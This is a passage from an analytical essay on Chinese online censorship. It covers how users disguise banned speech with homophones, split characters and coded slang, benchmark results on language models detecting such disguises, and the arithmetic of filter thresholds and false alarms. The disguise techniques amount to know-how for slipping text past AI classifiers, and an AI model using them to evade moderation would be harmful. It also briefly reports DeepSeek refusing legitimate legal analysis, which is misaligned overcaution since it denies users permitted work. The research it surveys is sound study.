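Roberts accepts that censorship can drive people to evade it. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) argue in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* that a sudden ban gives people a reason to learn evasion because it takes away something they are used to. When China blocked Instagram in 2014, many users crossed the national firewall for the first time to get it back. The tools they used also gave them access to Twitter, YouTube and Wikipedia. A report on one of Roberts's talks, APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, describes these users moving from pictures of pop stars to political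 material.

Crises have a similar effect, because people take more trouble to find information when their safety depends on it. Roberts told Chen that evasion increased during the Covid-19 outbreak. The relay of the Ai Fen interview is a good example, though it was also a protest against the interview's deletion.

The objection is weaker for a pun that only a few hundred people have seen. If it is deleted, they may miss it, but nobody else will know it existed. The grass mud horse was different because it was already famous when the authorities turned against it. A censor who wants to avoid a backlash should therefore act early and say nothing, and Chinese platforms have increasingly censored without telling users. By 2012 Weibo was making some blocked posts look published to the people who wrote them. In 2013 WeChat still told users when it had blocked a message, and at one point named the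 offending keyword. By June 2016 it had stopped notifying them.

Silence has another advantage for the censor. Users who get a warning know at once that a word is on the list and can try a different one. Without a warning, they have to ask the recipient or check from a second account, and they may not think to. A public campaign gives up some of this advantage because it needs publicity to frighten users.

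### Which lessons depend on state power

Batke and Edelson call a company's deletions censorship when a government demands them and can impose real consequences for refusing, and content moderation when the company is enforcing its own rules. Most of the technical measures would serve either purpose. Any platform can list variants, look for combinations of words, store fingerprints of banned pictures and pay people to read doubtful posts. It can also delay posts, for instance by keeping a fast-spreading one out of its recommendations until somebody has read it.

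Account penalties carry over less well. Someone who loses an account on an ordinary platform can often open another or move to a rival. In China, a replacement account needs a verified identity, rival platforms have to enforce the same laws, and the penalty for an illegal post can be jail. Holding group moderators liable and threatening to remove a whole app also depend on state power. Governments in many democracies couldn't simply copy these measures because, as Roberts told The Monkey Cage, laws protecting free speech limit their use of fear and friction.

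It is hard to tell how much of the Chinese system's success comes from coercion. Researchers can measure which posts disappear and how quickly, but test accounts can't show how much users fear for their jobs and families, and people who are too frightened to post leave no data. King and colleagues thought that violence, threats and the resulting self-censorship were probably the most important things their study had missed. If fear prevents many people from trying, a moderator who can copy only the software should expect more attempts at evasion than Chinese censors face. Catching a post late would also achieve less, because it would do little to deter the next one.

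## Whether current models can read disguised Chinese

Language models can detect offensive wordplay only if they can understand it, and researchers have been testing this on Chinese since at least 2024. In most tests, researchers take posts that people have labelled offensive or harmless, disguise some of the words, and ask a model which posts are offensive. If the model does worse on the disguised posts, it has failed to understand some of the disguised words.

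Nearly all of these tests use insults instead of political speech, presumably because large public collections of labelled insults exist. This could bias the results in either direction. An insult often comes with an angry tone, which a model may pick up even if it can't read the key word, while a comment about when the tulips will bloom has no such tone. But an insult can depend on a single word, whereas a post about a protest usually contains other clues. The tests are therefore better evidence about how well models read disguised characters than about how well a political filter would work.

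### Sound

Researchers often score the models by F1, which combines recall (the share of offensive posts that the model flags) with precision (the share of its flags that are correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score lies closer to the lower of the two shares.

For *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) took 4,582 posts, half of them offensive, and used software to replace about 30% of the characters with homophones or emojis. Ma's and Wu's teams later tested their programs on the resulting collection. GPT-4o's F1, averaged over the offensive and harmless classes, was 0.796 on the plain posts, 0.727 on the homophones and 0.754 on the emojis. The team also tried giving the models the pinyin along with the text and judged it unhelpful. It didn't help the three smaller models, but GPT-4o's score on homophones rose slightly, to 0.741.

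Software that picks homophones from a dictionary is more predictable than people, so Guo and colleagues collected 500 real comments from Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English). In each comment, the writer had replaced part of the text with similar-sounding characters, letters or digits. Half of the comments were offensive, and in the rest the odd spelling was usually a joke or a typing mistake.

The best of the seven models was OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, with an F1 of 0.672. It flagged 136 of the 250 offensive comments, a recall of 0.544, and only 19 of the harmless ones, which gave it a precision of 0.877. Its F1 was low because it missed nearly half of the offensive comments, not because it was guessing. A filter that flagged all 500 comments would have had almost the same F1, 0.667, but it would have been right only half the time, while o3-mini was right 73% of the time.

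The models rarely flagged harmless comments. GPT-4o flagged only 6 of 250, so it evidently didn't treat every strange spelling as a sign of an insult, whereas Wu's specially trained models may have done so.

One of the comments literally means "this building is sheltered from the wind", but read aloud it sounds like "this idiot has gone crazy". When the team asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, it wrote that it had found no homophones and that the sentence was an ordinary description. Like "Save the depositors of Dutch banks", the sentence looks normal, so the model has no cue to consider its pronunciation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the F1 of all five models the team tried it on, perhaps because they reasoned carefully about the literal meaning.

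Giving the models the pinyin worked better. GPT-4o caught 125 offensive comments instead of 109 and wrongly flagged 9 harmless ones instead of 6, which raised its F1 from 0.597 to 0.651, but it still missed half of the offensive comments. The F1 of Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized Chinese model, rose from 0.627 to 0.668. Guo and colleagues say that the pinyin recovers much of the lost accuracy, but they had no undisguised versions of the comments, so they couldn't measure how much accuracy was lost to the homophones.

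### Mixed disguises

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, tested eight types of disguise, including split characters, pinyin initials, emojis and characters in the wrong order. They started with 2,533 toxic sentences, disguised each one in all eight ways, and discarded versions that native speakers found hard to read. That left about 20,000 sentences, which they gave to nine models.

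All nine models did worse on the disguised sentences, but the size of the drop varied widely. With instructions in Chinese, o3-mini flagged 92% of the plain sentences and 70% of the disguised ones. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 83% to 60%, while Qwen-turbo only fell from 91% to 86%. The language of the instructions could matter more than the disguise. GPT-4o flagged 73% of the disguised sentences with Chinese instructions, but only 44% with English ones.

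One of the eight changes, replacing simplified characters with the traditional ones used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, left most models' detection rates about the same or raised them. A traditional character can look very different from its simplified form, but both are common in the models' training data. Detection seems to depend on how familiar the new form is rather than how much it differs from the old one.

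Yang and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, on three of the eight types. They either put ten worked examples of a disguise in the prompt or fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on as few as ten examples.

| | Disguised toxic sentences flagged, by type | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 51% to 73% | 2.7% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 87% to 92% | 4.0% |
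| Fine-tuning on ten examples | 95% to 99% | 30.6% |

For two of the three types, fine-tuning raised detection from under 60% to over 98%. But the model also began flagging almost a third of harmless sentences, and training it on 20 or 40 examples didn't fix this. Native speakers who checked its answers found it had misinterpreted between 43% and 74% of the disguises, depending on the type. It had mostly learned to answer "toxic" more often, which Yang and colleagues call overcorrection. They accept that a larger training set might work better.

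Putting examples in the prompt is more useful to a censor, because it gives most of the gain with few extra false positives. The model still often misread the disguise. In one case it rightly flagged a sentence but took a split-up "monkey" for "dog". Such mistakes may not matter to a platform that only wants to hold a post for review. But the team hadn't chosen the harmless sentences for their wordplay, so the model might flag innocent puns more often than the measured 4%.

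Newer models are much better at restoring disguised text. *RiskChainBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on disguised versions of 600 messages like the ones spammers use to send people to gambling, pornography and fraud sites. The team, which includes researchers from Baidu and a Chinese police university, wrote the messages and used software to disguise each one in six ways, mixing homophones, lookalikes, split characters and emoji codes. The models had to restore each message, identify its purpose and recover the web address.

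GPT-5.4 recovered the address in 95% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 94% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 93%. The weakest model, Kimi K2.6, recovered it in 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol got only 1.1% of characters wrong, but it restored the whole message, purpose and address without any mistake just 73% of the time. A single wrong character counts as a failure, so if errors are scattered evenly, a 1.1% error rate will spoil more than a quarter of 30-character messages. A filter can detect a casino advertisement without restoring it perfectly, so the character error rate is more relevant to moderation.

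Models from two of the companies improved quickly. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in 2025, got 16% of characters wrong, ten times as many as GPT-5.4. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, recovered 85% of the addresses, while its predecessor recovered 35%. Some of the improvement may come from fewer unusable answers, which Liu and colleagues count as failures. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the results probably understate what a platform could do by December 2026.

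But the task is easier than moderation because the models were told that every message was disguised and that their job was to undo the disguise. GPT-4o failed with the sheltered building because it didn't detect that anything was disguised, and this test can't show whether newer models would do better there. The disguises also came from software that recorded its changes so that it could reverse them, and these regular changes may be easier to undo than a person's improvised ones.

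### Shape and text in pictures

In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) focused on how characters look. They altered 980 sentences in two ways, by splitting characters into their parts, so that 加 (*jiā*), "add", becomes 力口, and by replacing the parts with lookalikes from other writing systems, such as the Japanese カロ. They also marked the words in each sentence that mattered most for the verdict, then altered only those words, only the rest of the sentence, or both.

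Twelve models sorted the sentences into four categories: hostile to a group, abusive in some other way, harmless, or impossible to judge without more context. The first two count as harmful. The team made 176,916 comparisons, each between a model's verdict on an original sentence and its verdict on an altered version under the same instructions. After the alterations, the models' rate of missing harmful sentences rose by 6.1 percentage points, and their rate of wrongly flagging other sentences rose by 4.7 points. Of the verdicts that were correct on the original sentences, 75.7% stayed correct.

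The loss of nearly a quarter of the correct verdicts sounds much worse than those increases partly because it leaves out the wrong verdicts that happened to become right. The models had correctly classified only about half of the original sentences. For every 100 sentences, about 12 verdicts changed from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right, a net loss of 5 correct verdicts.

Hiding the important words accounts for only part of this. The models lost 23% of their correct verdicts when the team altered only the important words, 18% when it altered only the rest of the sentence, and 32% when it altered both. Strange characters seem to make a model's verdict less reliable even when the insult is unaltered.

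Two annotators looked at 572 of the altered characters and named the original in 99% of cases. But they saw one character at a time and knew they had to identify it, while the models had to judge whole sentences. The team had also thrown out any alteration that made the original unrecognisable. None of the human studies asked people to judge altered sentences, so the 99% doesn't show how much better people would have done at the models' task.

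People also found it hard to agree on the labels. Two annotators labelled each sentence independently, and their agreement was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues reviewed the disagreements and settled on one label for each sentence, but a model's answer that was marked wrong may have matched one annotator's label. This probably explains some of the low accuracy on the originals. Comparing each model with itself reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the answers are still scored against disputed labels.

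To see where the models went wrong, the team had them copy the text exactly as it appeared, then give their reading of the intended message, and then the verdict. Software compared each part with the correct answer and recorded the first mismatch.

- In 25% of cases, the model had already copied the text wrongly.
- In another 12%, it copied the text well enough but didn't recover the intended message.
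- In 33%, it did both but gave the wrong verdict.
- In 30%, it got everything right. (A handful of answers were unusable.)

These shares depend on how close a match the software required. With stricter or looser settings, copying errors ranged from 17% to 34% of cases and wrong verdicts from 27% to 39%. The software also misclassified some reading failures as wrong verdicts. In one published example, the model repeated the split characters without recombining them, but enough of the sentence matched the original for the software to count the message as recovered. The models also often misjudged the original sentences, so many of the wrong verdicts probably had nothing to do with the disguise.

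As in Fillies and colleagues' English test, the models could reach the right verdict without reading the sentence correctly. They gave the right verdict on about 45% of the altered sentences but got everything right on about 30%.

Warning the models that the text might be disguised helped little. On a subset of 157 sentences, it raised the share of correct verdicts they kept by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points on average. Two models from the Chinese developer of the Intern series gained more, 8 to 11 points when the team had altered the whole sentence. So a general warning doesn't solve the problem for most models, and the lack of one doesn't fully explain their errors.

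The models handled foreign lookalikes better when shown a picture of the sentence, keeping 81% of their correct verdicts compared with 76% from text, presumably because a picture preserves the resemblance that character codes lose. They handled split characters worse, keeping 78% from pictures compared with 84% from text. The team could give pictures to only ten of the twelve models, so the comparison is a little uneven.

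Putting ordinary writing into a clean picture, as in the old tactic of posting screenshots, hid almost nothing from the models. On the original sentences, they were right 64% of the time from pictures and 65% from text. But the team used large black type on a white background and didn't test anything like the rotated and scribbled-over screenshots that WeChat users posted in 2020.

Results differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. The table covers the same 157 sentences, presented as text without a warning. The last column averages the results for the two types of alteration when applied to the whole sentence.

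| Model | Correct on the originals | Correct verdicts kept after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67% | 95% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 63% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 66% | 48% |

Gemini kept more than 90% with each type of alteration, so nothing inherent to language models prevents them from reading these characters, and the other models could probably learn to do it too. But doing well on one test doesn't guarantee doing well on another. Qwen3.6-Plus came close to the top here but recovered only 39% of the web addresses in Liu's test.

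### Coded slang and new words

Some disguises can't be read from the shape or sound of the characters alone. In *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 抽象 (*chōuxiàng*, "abstract") language, a slang that developed around a Chinese live-streaming site from about 2015. Its users first used it to get insults past automatic censorship, but many people now write it for fun. It mixes puns, split characters, emojis, dialect and in-jokes. For example, 主播 (*zhǔbō*), "streamer", becomes 主包 (*zhǔbāo*), and 行吧 (*xíng ba*), "fine then", becomes 彳亍口巴.

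The models first had to translate 1,099 of these expressions into standard Chinese. A translation earned full marks if it kept the whole meaning and half marks if it kept the main point. DeepSeek-V3.2 came first with an average of 0.494 out of 1, and it got 45% of the expressions completely right. DeepSeek-V3.2 also graded all the answers, which could have favoured its own, but its grades agreed closely with people's in a sample of 150. Some mistranslations had nothing to do with the original meaning, such as when Qwen3-32B turned a viewer's request for a streamer to hurry up and start into a well-known tongue-twister about 800 soldiers running up a hill.

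In another task, the models had to choose an expression's meaning from several options. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 got 94 out of 100 right, although it had scored only 0.448 in translation. GPT-5.2 got 82 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 75. The task used difficult expressions and wrong answers designed to mislead, so easier material doesn't explain the gap between the two tasks.

Choosing is easier because the model is given the possible meanings and only has to check which one fits. A censor's filter works somewhat similarly, since it checks posts against known subjects and doesn't need to translate them. But most posts on a real platform have no hidden meaning, while in the test one of the options was always right. The 94% therefore measures how well Doubao can match an expression to its hidden meaning when that meaning is among the options. A filter must also detect which posts have a hidden meaning.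 On a third task, judging whether an expression was toxic, Doubao was right 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Lin and colleagues also compared the models with people on a fill-in task, in which they chose the slang expression that best suited a conversation. Three people who knew the slang got 95% right, and two who didn't got 64%. Doubao got 78% and GPT-5.2 got 56%. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, but the difference between the two groups is large. The results suggest that a human censor who doesn't know a community's slang may be no better at reading it than a good model.

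In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied words that have recently taken on an offensive meaning, such as "Android" for people of low status, the usage that Hu Chenfeng popularised. The team, which includes researchers from the Chinese government's internet emergency response centre, compiled 974 such terms, including some for politically sensitive subjects. They tested models on 490 toxic sentences and 134 harmless ones that also contained new words.

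Among commercial moderation services, Google's Perspective caught only 6% of the toxic sentences, Tencent's service 17%, and two from Alibaba 21% and 26%. Baidu's caught none, but it also caught none of the openly offensive sentences in a separate test, so it may not be designed to detect insults. Language models did far better, with GPT-4o catching 56%, Qwen3-Max 86% and Gemini 3 Flash 92%. Gemini wrongly flagged only about 4 of the 134 harmless sentences. If Chinese platforms still rely on moderation services like these, their filters may be much weaker than current technology allows.

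More recent models generally did better, which Cui and colleagues attribute to more recent knowledge. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because part of it comes from newer models having had more chance to see the words in training. A model that finished training in 2025 can recognise a 2024 coinage because people have used and explained it since.

A platform can give a model newer information by letting it search the web. The team trained a small version of Qwen2.5 to look up suspicious words before classifying a sentence, and it caught 93% of the toxic sentences, slightly more than Gemini. Searching helped most with terms the original model didn't recognize, where the trained model caught 94%, compared with 85% for a version trained without search. One such term was "spring mountain philosophy", a dig at people who scheme against others, from the 2024 Lunar New Year gala.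 The original model, whose training ended before the gala, made up a meaning, while the trained model found the real one by searching.

However, the way the team compiled its list favours search. The team included a term only if another language model, Qwen3-Max, could identify a toxic meaning from the first page of Google results. The test therefore left out every coinage that nobody had yet explained online. In October 2026 some Douyin users had to ask what "68 and its two demon neighbours" meant, and a model searching the web at the time might have found no explanation.

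## What it costs to block more and to keep up with new coinages

A platform that can't tell what a new joke means can still hold every suspicious-looking post, but it will hold many innocent ones too. Better models might remove this trade-off or only move it somewhere else. The outcome depends on how many innocent posts a filter flags and how soon people change their wording after engineers measure the filter's accuracy.

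### Choosing a threshold

A classifier estimates the probability that a post is forbidden. The operator chooses a decision threshold, and the platform holds any post whose probability is above it. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden posts but also more innocent ones. A language model that only answers yes or no also has a threshold, set by its instructions. A model told to "flag anything that might refer to a protest" will flag more posts than one told to "flag clear calls to protest".

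The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that missing a forbidden post costs the platform *M*, holding an innocent one costs *H*, and a post has probability *q* of being forbidden. Publishing the post costs *qM* on average, and holding it costs (1 − *q*)*H*. Holding is cheaper when

*q* > *H* / (*H* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the platform should hold any post with more than a 10% chance of breaking its rules. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the threshold drops to 1%. Censors made much the same choice in 2014 when they put "today" on a blocklist around the Tiananmen anniversary, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer posts.

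### A filter that is right 99% of the time

If a site has 100 million posts a day, about as many as Weibo had a decade ago, and 1 in 10,000 is forbidden, it has 10,000 forbidden posts a day. A filter that is right 99% of the time on both forbidden and innocent posts would catch 9,900 of them, but it would also flag 1% of the 99,990,000 innocent posts, or 999,900. About 99 of every 100 posts in the review queue would be innocent.

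Reading the whole queue at 50 posts a minute takes about 337 hours. That is about 22 times the 15 hours a day that the 2015 homophone study estimated for a single keyword. The table shows what happens if the filter gets better at recognising innocent posts and still catches 99% of the forbidden ones.

| Accuracy on innocent posts | Innocent posts flagged per day | Share of flagged posts that are forbidden | Reading time per day |
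|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 999,900 | 1% | 337 hours |
| 99.9% | 99,990 | 9% | 37 hours |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 50% | 7 hours |

Even the worst of these filters is affordable if people check what it flags. Checking those items would take 42 people eight hours each, or about 100 people at the slower pace of 10,000 items a day each that the search engine worker described in 2024. The best filter would need one reviewer.

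Deleting flagged posts automatically would be much more annoying for users. With the 99% filter, someone who writes ten innocent posts a day would lose one every ten days on average. With the 99.9% filter, they would lose one every hundred days.

A second check also helps a lot. If the reviewers are right 99% of the time too, they will delete about 10,000 of the 999,900 innocent posts and 9,801 of the 9,900 forbidden ones. A stronger model could do this second check instead, so that people read only what both models flag. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but they often won't. For example, both could wrongly flag a real post about Dutch banks.

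### Whether real filters are that accurate

The published tests of Chinese wordplay found false positive rates much higher than 0.1%. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 6 of Guo's 250 harmless comments, or 2.4%, which on this imaginary site would mean 2.4 million posts a day. Many of those comments had odd spellings, so the rate for ordinary posts should be lower, but the test is far too small to show by how much. To be 95% confident that a filter flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless posts, a tester would need to run it on about 3,000 of them without a single false positive.

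Attempts to catch more can also flag far too many harmless posts. One fine-tuned model began flagging almost a third of harmless sentences, and at that rate it would hold about 30 million posts a day here.

Choosing a different model can have much the same effect as moving the threshold. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), whose title literally translates the restaurant code 报吃, tested whether models could tell which Chinese reviews contained coded language. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but also raised more false alarms. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance of the two. A platform that compared models only by how many coded reviews they found might mistake a model that flags more reviews overall for one that is better at recognizing coded language.

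There is less evidence about the systems that platforms actually use. *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) tested an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found a "notable gap" between its decisions and those of human censors. The paper concluded that the system's main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. Such a system can be useful even when many of its decisions are wrong, because it can put the riskiest posts at the top of the queue.

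### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that no improvement in AI will free a government from this choice, which they call the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". A low threshold punishes innocent people, who come to resent the government and learn that obeying the rules doesn't protect them, while a high one lets real opponents organise unseen. Letting software act alone multiplies its mistakes, but making people confirm each alert creates a backlog.

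They give three reasons why better AI won't help. The first is that real threats are rare. If a 99% accurate system scans a million people, ten of whom are threats, it will flag about 10,000 innocent people, and they write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic".

More processing power can't make threats more common, but a better model can improve accuracy. At 99.9% accuracy, the system would flag 1,000 innocent people, and at 99.99% it would flag 100. The same improvement cuts the reading time on the imaginary site from 337 hours to 37. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that a trade-off remains unless the filter is perfect, and they also say that better AI can shift where it appears. But needing five reviewers a day is a small burden for a company the size of Tencent.

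Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument is stronger for flagging people than for filtering posts. A person whom the police wrongly treat as a threat may lose a job or their freedom, which is hard to undo, while someone whose post appears an hour late may not notice. They accept that AI can filter content "with predictable cues" and sort leads for human reviewers, but they consider it much less reliable for picking dangerous people out of a population when the police have no prior suspicion of anyone.

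Forbidden posts are more common than dissidents, because the Chinese rules cover much more than dissent. If 1 in 100 posts broke the rules, half the posts flagged by the 99% filter would be forbidden. A government that bans more kinds of speech therefore has a smaller share of false alarms among its flags, but only because it counts many harmless posts as violations.

Their other two reasons, which don't depend on rarity, are that people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and that officials and vendors distort its data. Officials may hide alerts if they are ordered to keep the peace or inflate them if ordered to be vigilant, and vendors exaggerate how well their software works. Better models alone don't fix either problem.

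### Tightening and loosening

Anastasopoulos and Lian say the calibration dilemma produces "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control at sensitive moments, provokes a backlash, and then loosens abruptly. Their main example is China's pandemic policy. A health app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red one could confine them to their home. Some people got red codes by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. Users were discussing these protests as "Dutch banks". After the blank-paper protests that November, the government dropped most restrictions on 7 December, while the police detained some of the protesters.

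This is a poor test of what happens to a content filter. The Henan codes weren't prediction errors, because officials changed them on purpose. The government also had economic and medical reasons to end the lockdowns, and it kept suppressing discussion of the protests after relaxing the health rules.

The record of censorship itself looks more orderly. Weibo blocked extra words around the Tiananmen anniversary, and WeChat blocked the Lianyungang strike terms in August 2016 but not in November. The cost formula would predict both if the danger of a miss rises for a while and then falls. The reopening of the Ai Fen story on WeChat in March 2020 looks closer to an abrupt reversal, since it followed days of public defiance, but officials may have had other reasons for it.

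A newer rule could slow such adjustments. Since March 2022, platforms whose recommendation systems can sway public opinion have had to file details of those systems with the regulator and update the filing when the systems change. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that major updates can trigger a security review. They don't show that these reviews have delayed any change to a moderation filter, and adding a line to a language model's prompt seems too minor to need a review.

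### When the wording changes

The calculations so far assume that the filter stays as accurate as it was in testing. Suppose a fifth of the 10,000 forbidden posts start to use a new code, which the filter catches only 10% of the time. It now catches 7,920 of the 8,000 ordinary posts and 200 of the 2,000 coded ones. Without any change to the model, its misses rise from 100 to 1,880 a day.

The operator could lower the threshold, but if catching half of the coded posts means flagging 5% of innocent posts, the queue grows to about five million posts, or 1,670 hours of reading. Or the operator could leave the threshold alone and add the code to the prompt once a reviewer works it out. This adds almost no false positives if the code is a distinctive phrase, but users can keep using it for the hours or days the reviewer needs. Better models reduce the trade-off for wording they understand, but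 each new coinage brings some of it back until the platform notices.

Engineers call this kind of change concept drift. A test of the English slang used by the youngest internet users suggests that it affects human moderators too. The technology news site 404 Media reports that children scored between 92% and 98% on the test's three parts, while professional moderators scored 72%, 45% and 38%, barely better than parents. According to the article, this slang also changes so fast that a model trained on it could be out of date within six months. A platform that replaced its software with more moderators would still have to teach them the new words.

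### The authoritarian data problem

Drift may be worse in a country where people are afraid to speak. Eddie Yang, a political scientist now at Purdue University, studies the shortage of training examples that Law describes and calls it the "authoritarian data problem". Yang presents it in an early version of the argument, *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma* (Yang, 2023), as a new form of an old problem for dictators, whose subjects hide their opinions from them.

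Yang tested the idea on Chinese censorship data, examining how well AI could censor after learning from text written under different amounts of repression. Yang used a model developed by a Chinese social media company to score the political sensitivity of 10 million Weibo posts. The fullest public account is by the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Farrell doesn't name the company or explain how Yang got the model.

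There were four main results.

- The AI censored less accurately when there had been more censorship beforehand.
- The drop was larger during political crises, "when people reveal their true preferences", as Yang puts it.
- Adding more posts from Chinese platforms brought only negligible improvement.
- Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where China's censors couldn't delete them, improved accuracy significantly.

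Neither Yang's abstracts nor Farrell's account gives the size of these effects. A drop in accuracy from 99% to 98% would fit their descriptions as well as a drop from 99% to 70%, but only the larger drop would worry a censor much.

The crisis result is the most important one for disguised writing. In quiet times, people avoid certain subjects, so the model's training data contains few examples of them. When something shocking happens, many people write about those subjects at once, and the model has to judge posts unlike any it was trained on. The unfamiliar wording is a problem for a filter whether or not people express their true opinions in a crisis, which one reader of Farrell's post doubted.

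A crisis also changes the base rate of forbidden posts. If they rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 on the imaginary site, there would be a million of them a day. The 99% filter would flag 990,000 of them and 990,000 innocent posts, so the queue would only double, and half the posts in it would be forbidden. The false alarms that Anastasopoulos and Lian emphasise would become less of a problem than before, while misses would become more of one. Even at 99% the filter would miss 10,000 posts a day, and if unfamiliar wording cut its detection rate to 80%, it would miss 200,000.

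The argument has a weak point, however. Chinese platforms must keep records of the illegal content they find, so they can train filters on posts they have removed from public view, including users' failed attempts at disguise. They can't collect what people were too frightened to write. The data problem should therefore be worst where fear keeps the most people silent, but the censor also has the least need for a filter there, at least until a crisis makes people bolder.

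### Models trained on the world's text

Yang's Twitter result suggests a way around the problem. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) describe how censored text from authoritarian countries influences AI in democracies, while uncensored text from democracies helps AI repress people elsewhere. But Law stresses that imported posts don't make up for the missing ones. Both could be right if foreign data closes only part of the gap.

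A large language model gets much of this foreign data without anyone collecting it for censorship. Its training text probably includes Chinese posts from abroad, news from Taiwan and Hong Kong, and English articles explaining what "May 35th" means. Some of the most useful material comes from people documenting censorship, such as China Digital Times, which publishes pages of sensitive words. A classifier trained only on Weibo posts would have little of this data.

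Censorship still shapes the mixture of Chinese text. Yang (2024) notes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, and that Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, turned each encyclopedia into word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that record which words appear in similar contexts. They found that words such as "democracy" and "freedom" had very different associations with adjectives in the two encyclopedias.

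The same influence reaches American chatbots. In *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that China's state-coordinated media affect models that the Chinese government doesn't regulate. Fortune (2026) reports that another part of the study used 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. Those with less press freedom tended to get more favourable descriptions when the researchers asked in the local language instead of English.

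These studies, though, measure how a model describes governments and political ideas. A model that praises the Communist Party may still recognise an insult to it, because moderation requires familiarity with what critics say and how they say it, but not agreement with them.

A Chinese company could create a more direct problem by training its model to avoid politics and then using it as a censor. In an interview for Rory Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Roberts described asking DeepSeek to analyse Chinese legal documents and finding that it sometimes refused or got things wrong. Roberts linked this to Yang's argument, since an AI that doesn't handle politics well may be a poor judge of political posts. But the problem looks avoidable, because a company can train a separate version for moderation without the refusals.

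Pretraining on the world's text therefore weakens Yang's argument considerably when people outside China have already discussed the subject. It weakens the argument much less for a crisis that has just begun, because even people abroad may not yet have explained the new jokes. A good test would be to give a current model a written rule and posts from a crisis that began after its training ended, then compare its decisions with those of censors who lived through the crisis.

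### Finding new codes automatically

Platforms might also use software to find new coinages before human reviewers do. Most published research on this concerns English. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, looked for dog whistles, phrases that seem ordinary to most people but carry a second, often hateful message for those who know the code. For example, some people use "dual citizens" to accuse American Jews of disloyalty.

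The researchers gave each program a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles in it, and the program had to find the rest. Older methods, which look for words that appear in similar contexts to the known ones, did very badly.

The team's own program, EarShot, turns every post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each post containing a known dog whistle, it finds the post with the most similar numbers, then prompts a language model to list any dog whistles in these neighbouring posts. A more cautious version first filters the posts for hate speech or dog whistles, then picks out prominent words with a simpler program. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and for the best cautious version on Twitter.

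| Collection | Version | Hidden terms found | Suggestions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 Reddit posts, all with a dog whistle | Llama lists the terms | 47% | 15% |
| About 300,000 posts from Gab, a far-right site | Llama lists the terms | 21% | 2.4% |
| 7 million tweets, a seventh with a dog whistle | Llama lists the terms | 60% | 0.9% |
| The same tweets | Cautious version | 1.5% | 10% |

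On Twitter, finding most of the hidden terms meant accepting thousands of wrong guesses. The percentages imply that Llama found about 82 of the 136 terms but suggested roughly 8,700, whereas the cautious version found only two.

Even a success rate under 1% can be useful, because checking suggested terms is a much smaller job than checking posts. If a reviewer needs a minute to look up each suggestion, 8,700 of them take 145 hours, and each correct term may then catch thousands of posts. Some suggestions counted as wrong may also have been real dog whistles that weren't on the researchers' list. But one in seven of the tweets contained a known dog whistle, far more than on any normal platform. With rarer codes, the suggestions would probably include even more mistakes.

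The kinds of terms the programs missed are more worrying for a censor. They included emojis, phrases with many innocent uses, such as "Federal Reserve", and newer coinages such as "jogger", a racist code word from 2020. The best versions mostly found older, well-known expressions, although they also found a few recent ones on Reddit. Sasse and colleagues used small models and suggest that larger ones might do better. They also warn that the list of dog whistles may have been in the models' training data, in which case even these results overstate how well the programs work.

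Another approach is to train a model on a community's own posts. De Kock, Riabi and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK* (short for "if you know, you know"), studied the private vocabulary of incels, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships, and of Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 to translate a Stormfront post. It correctly expanded an abbreviated Klan greeting but made up a meaning for the sign-off "KLASP". The translation still conveyed that the writer was looking for a Klan group, which is what a moderator would need to know.

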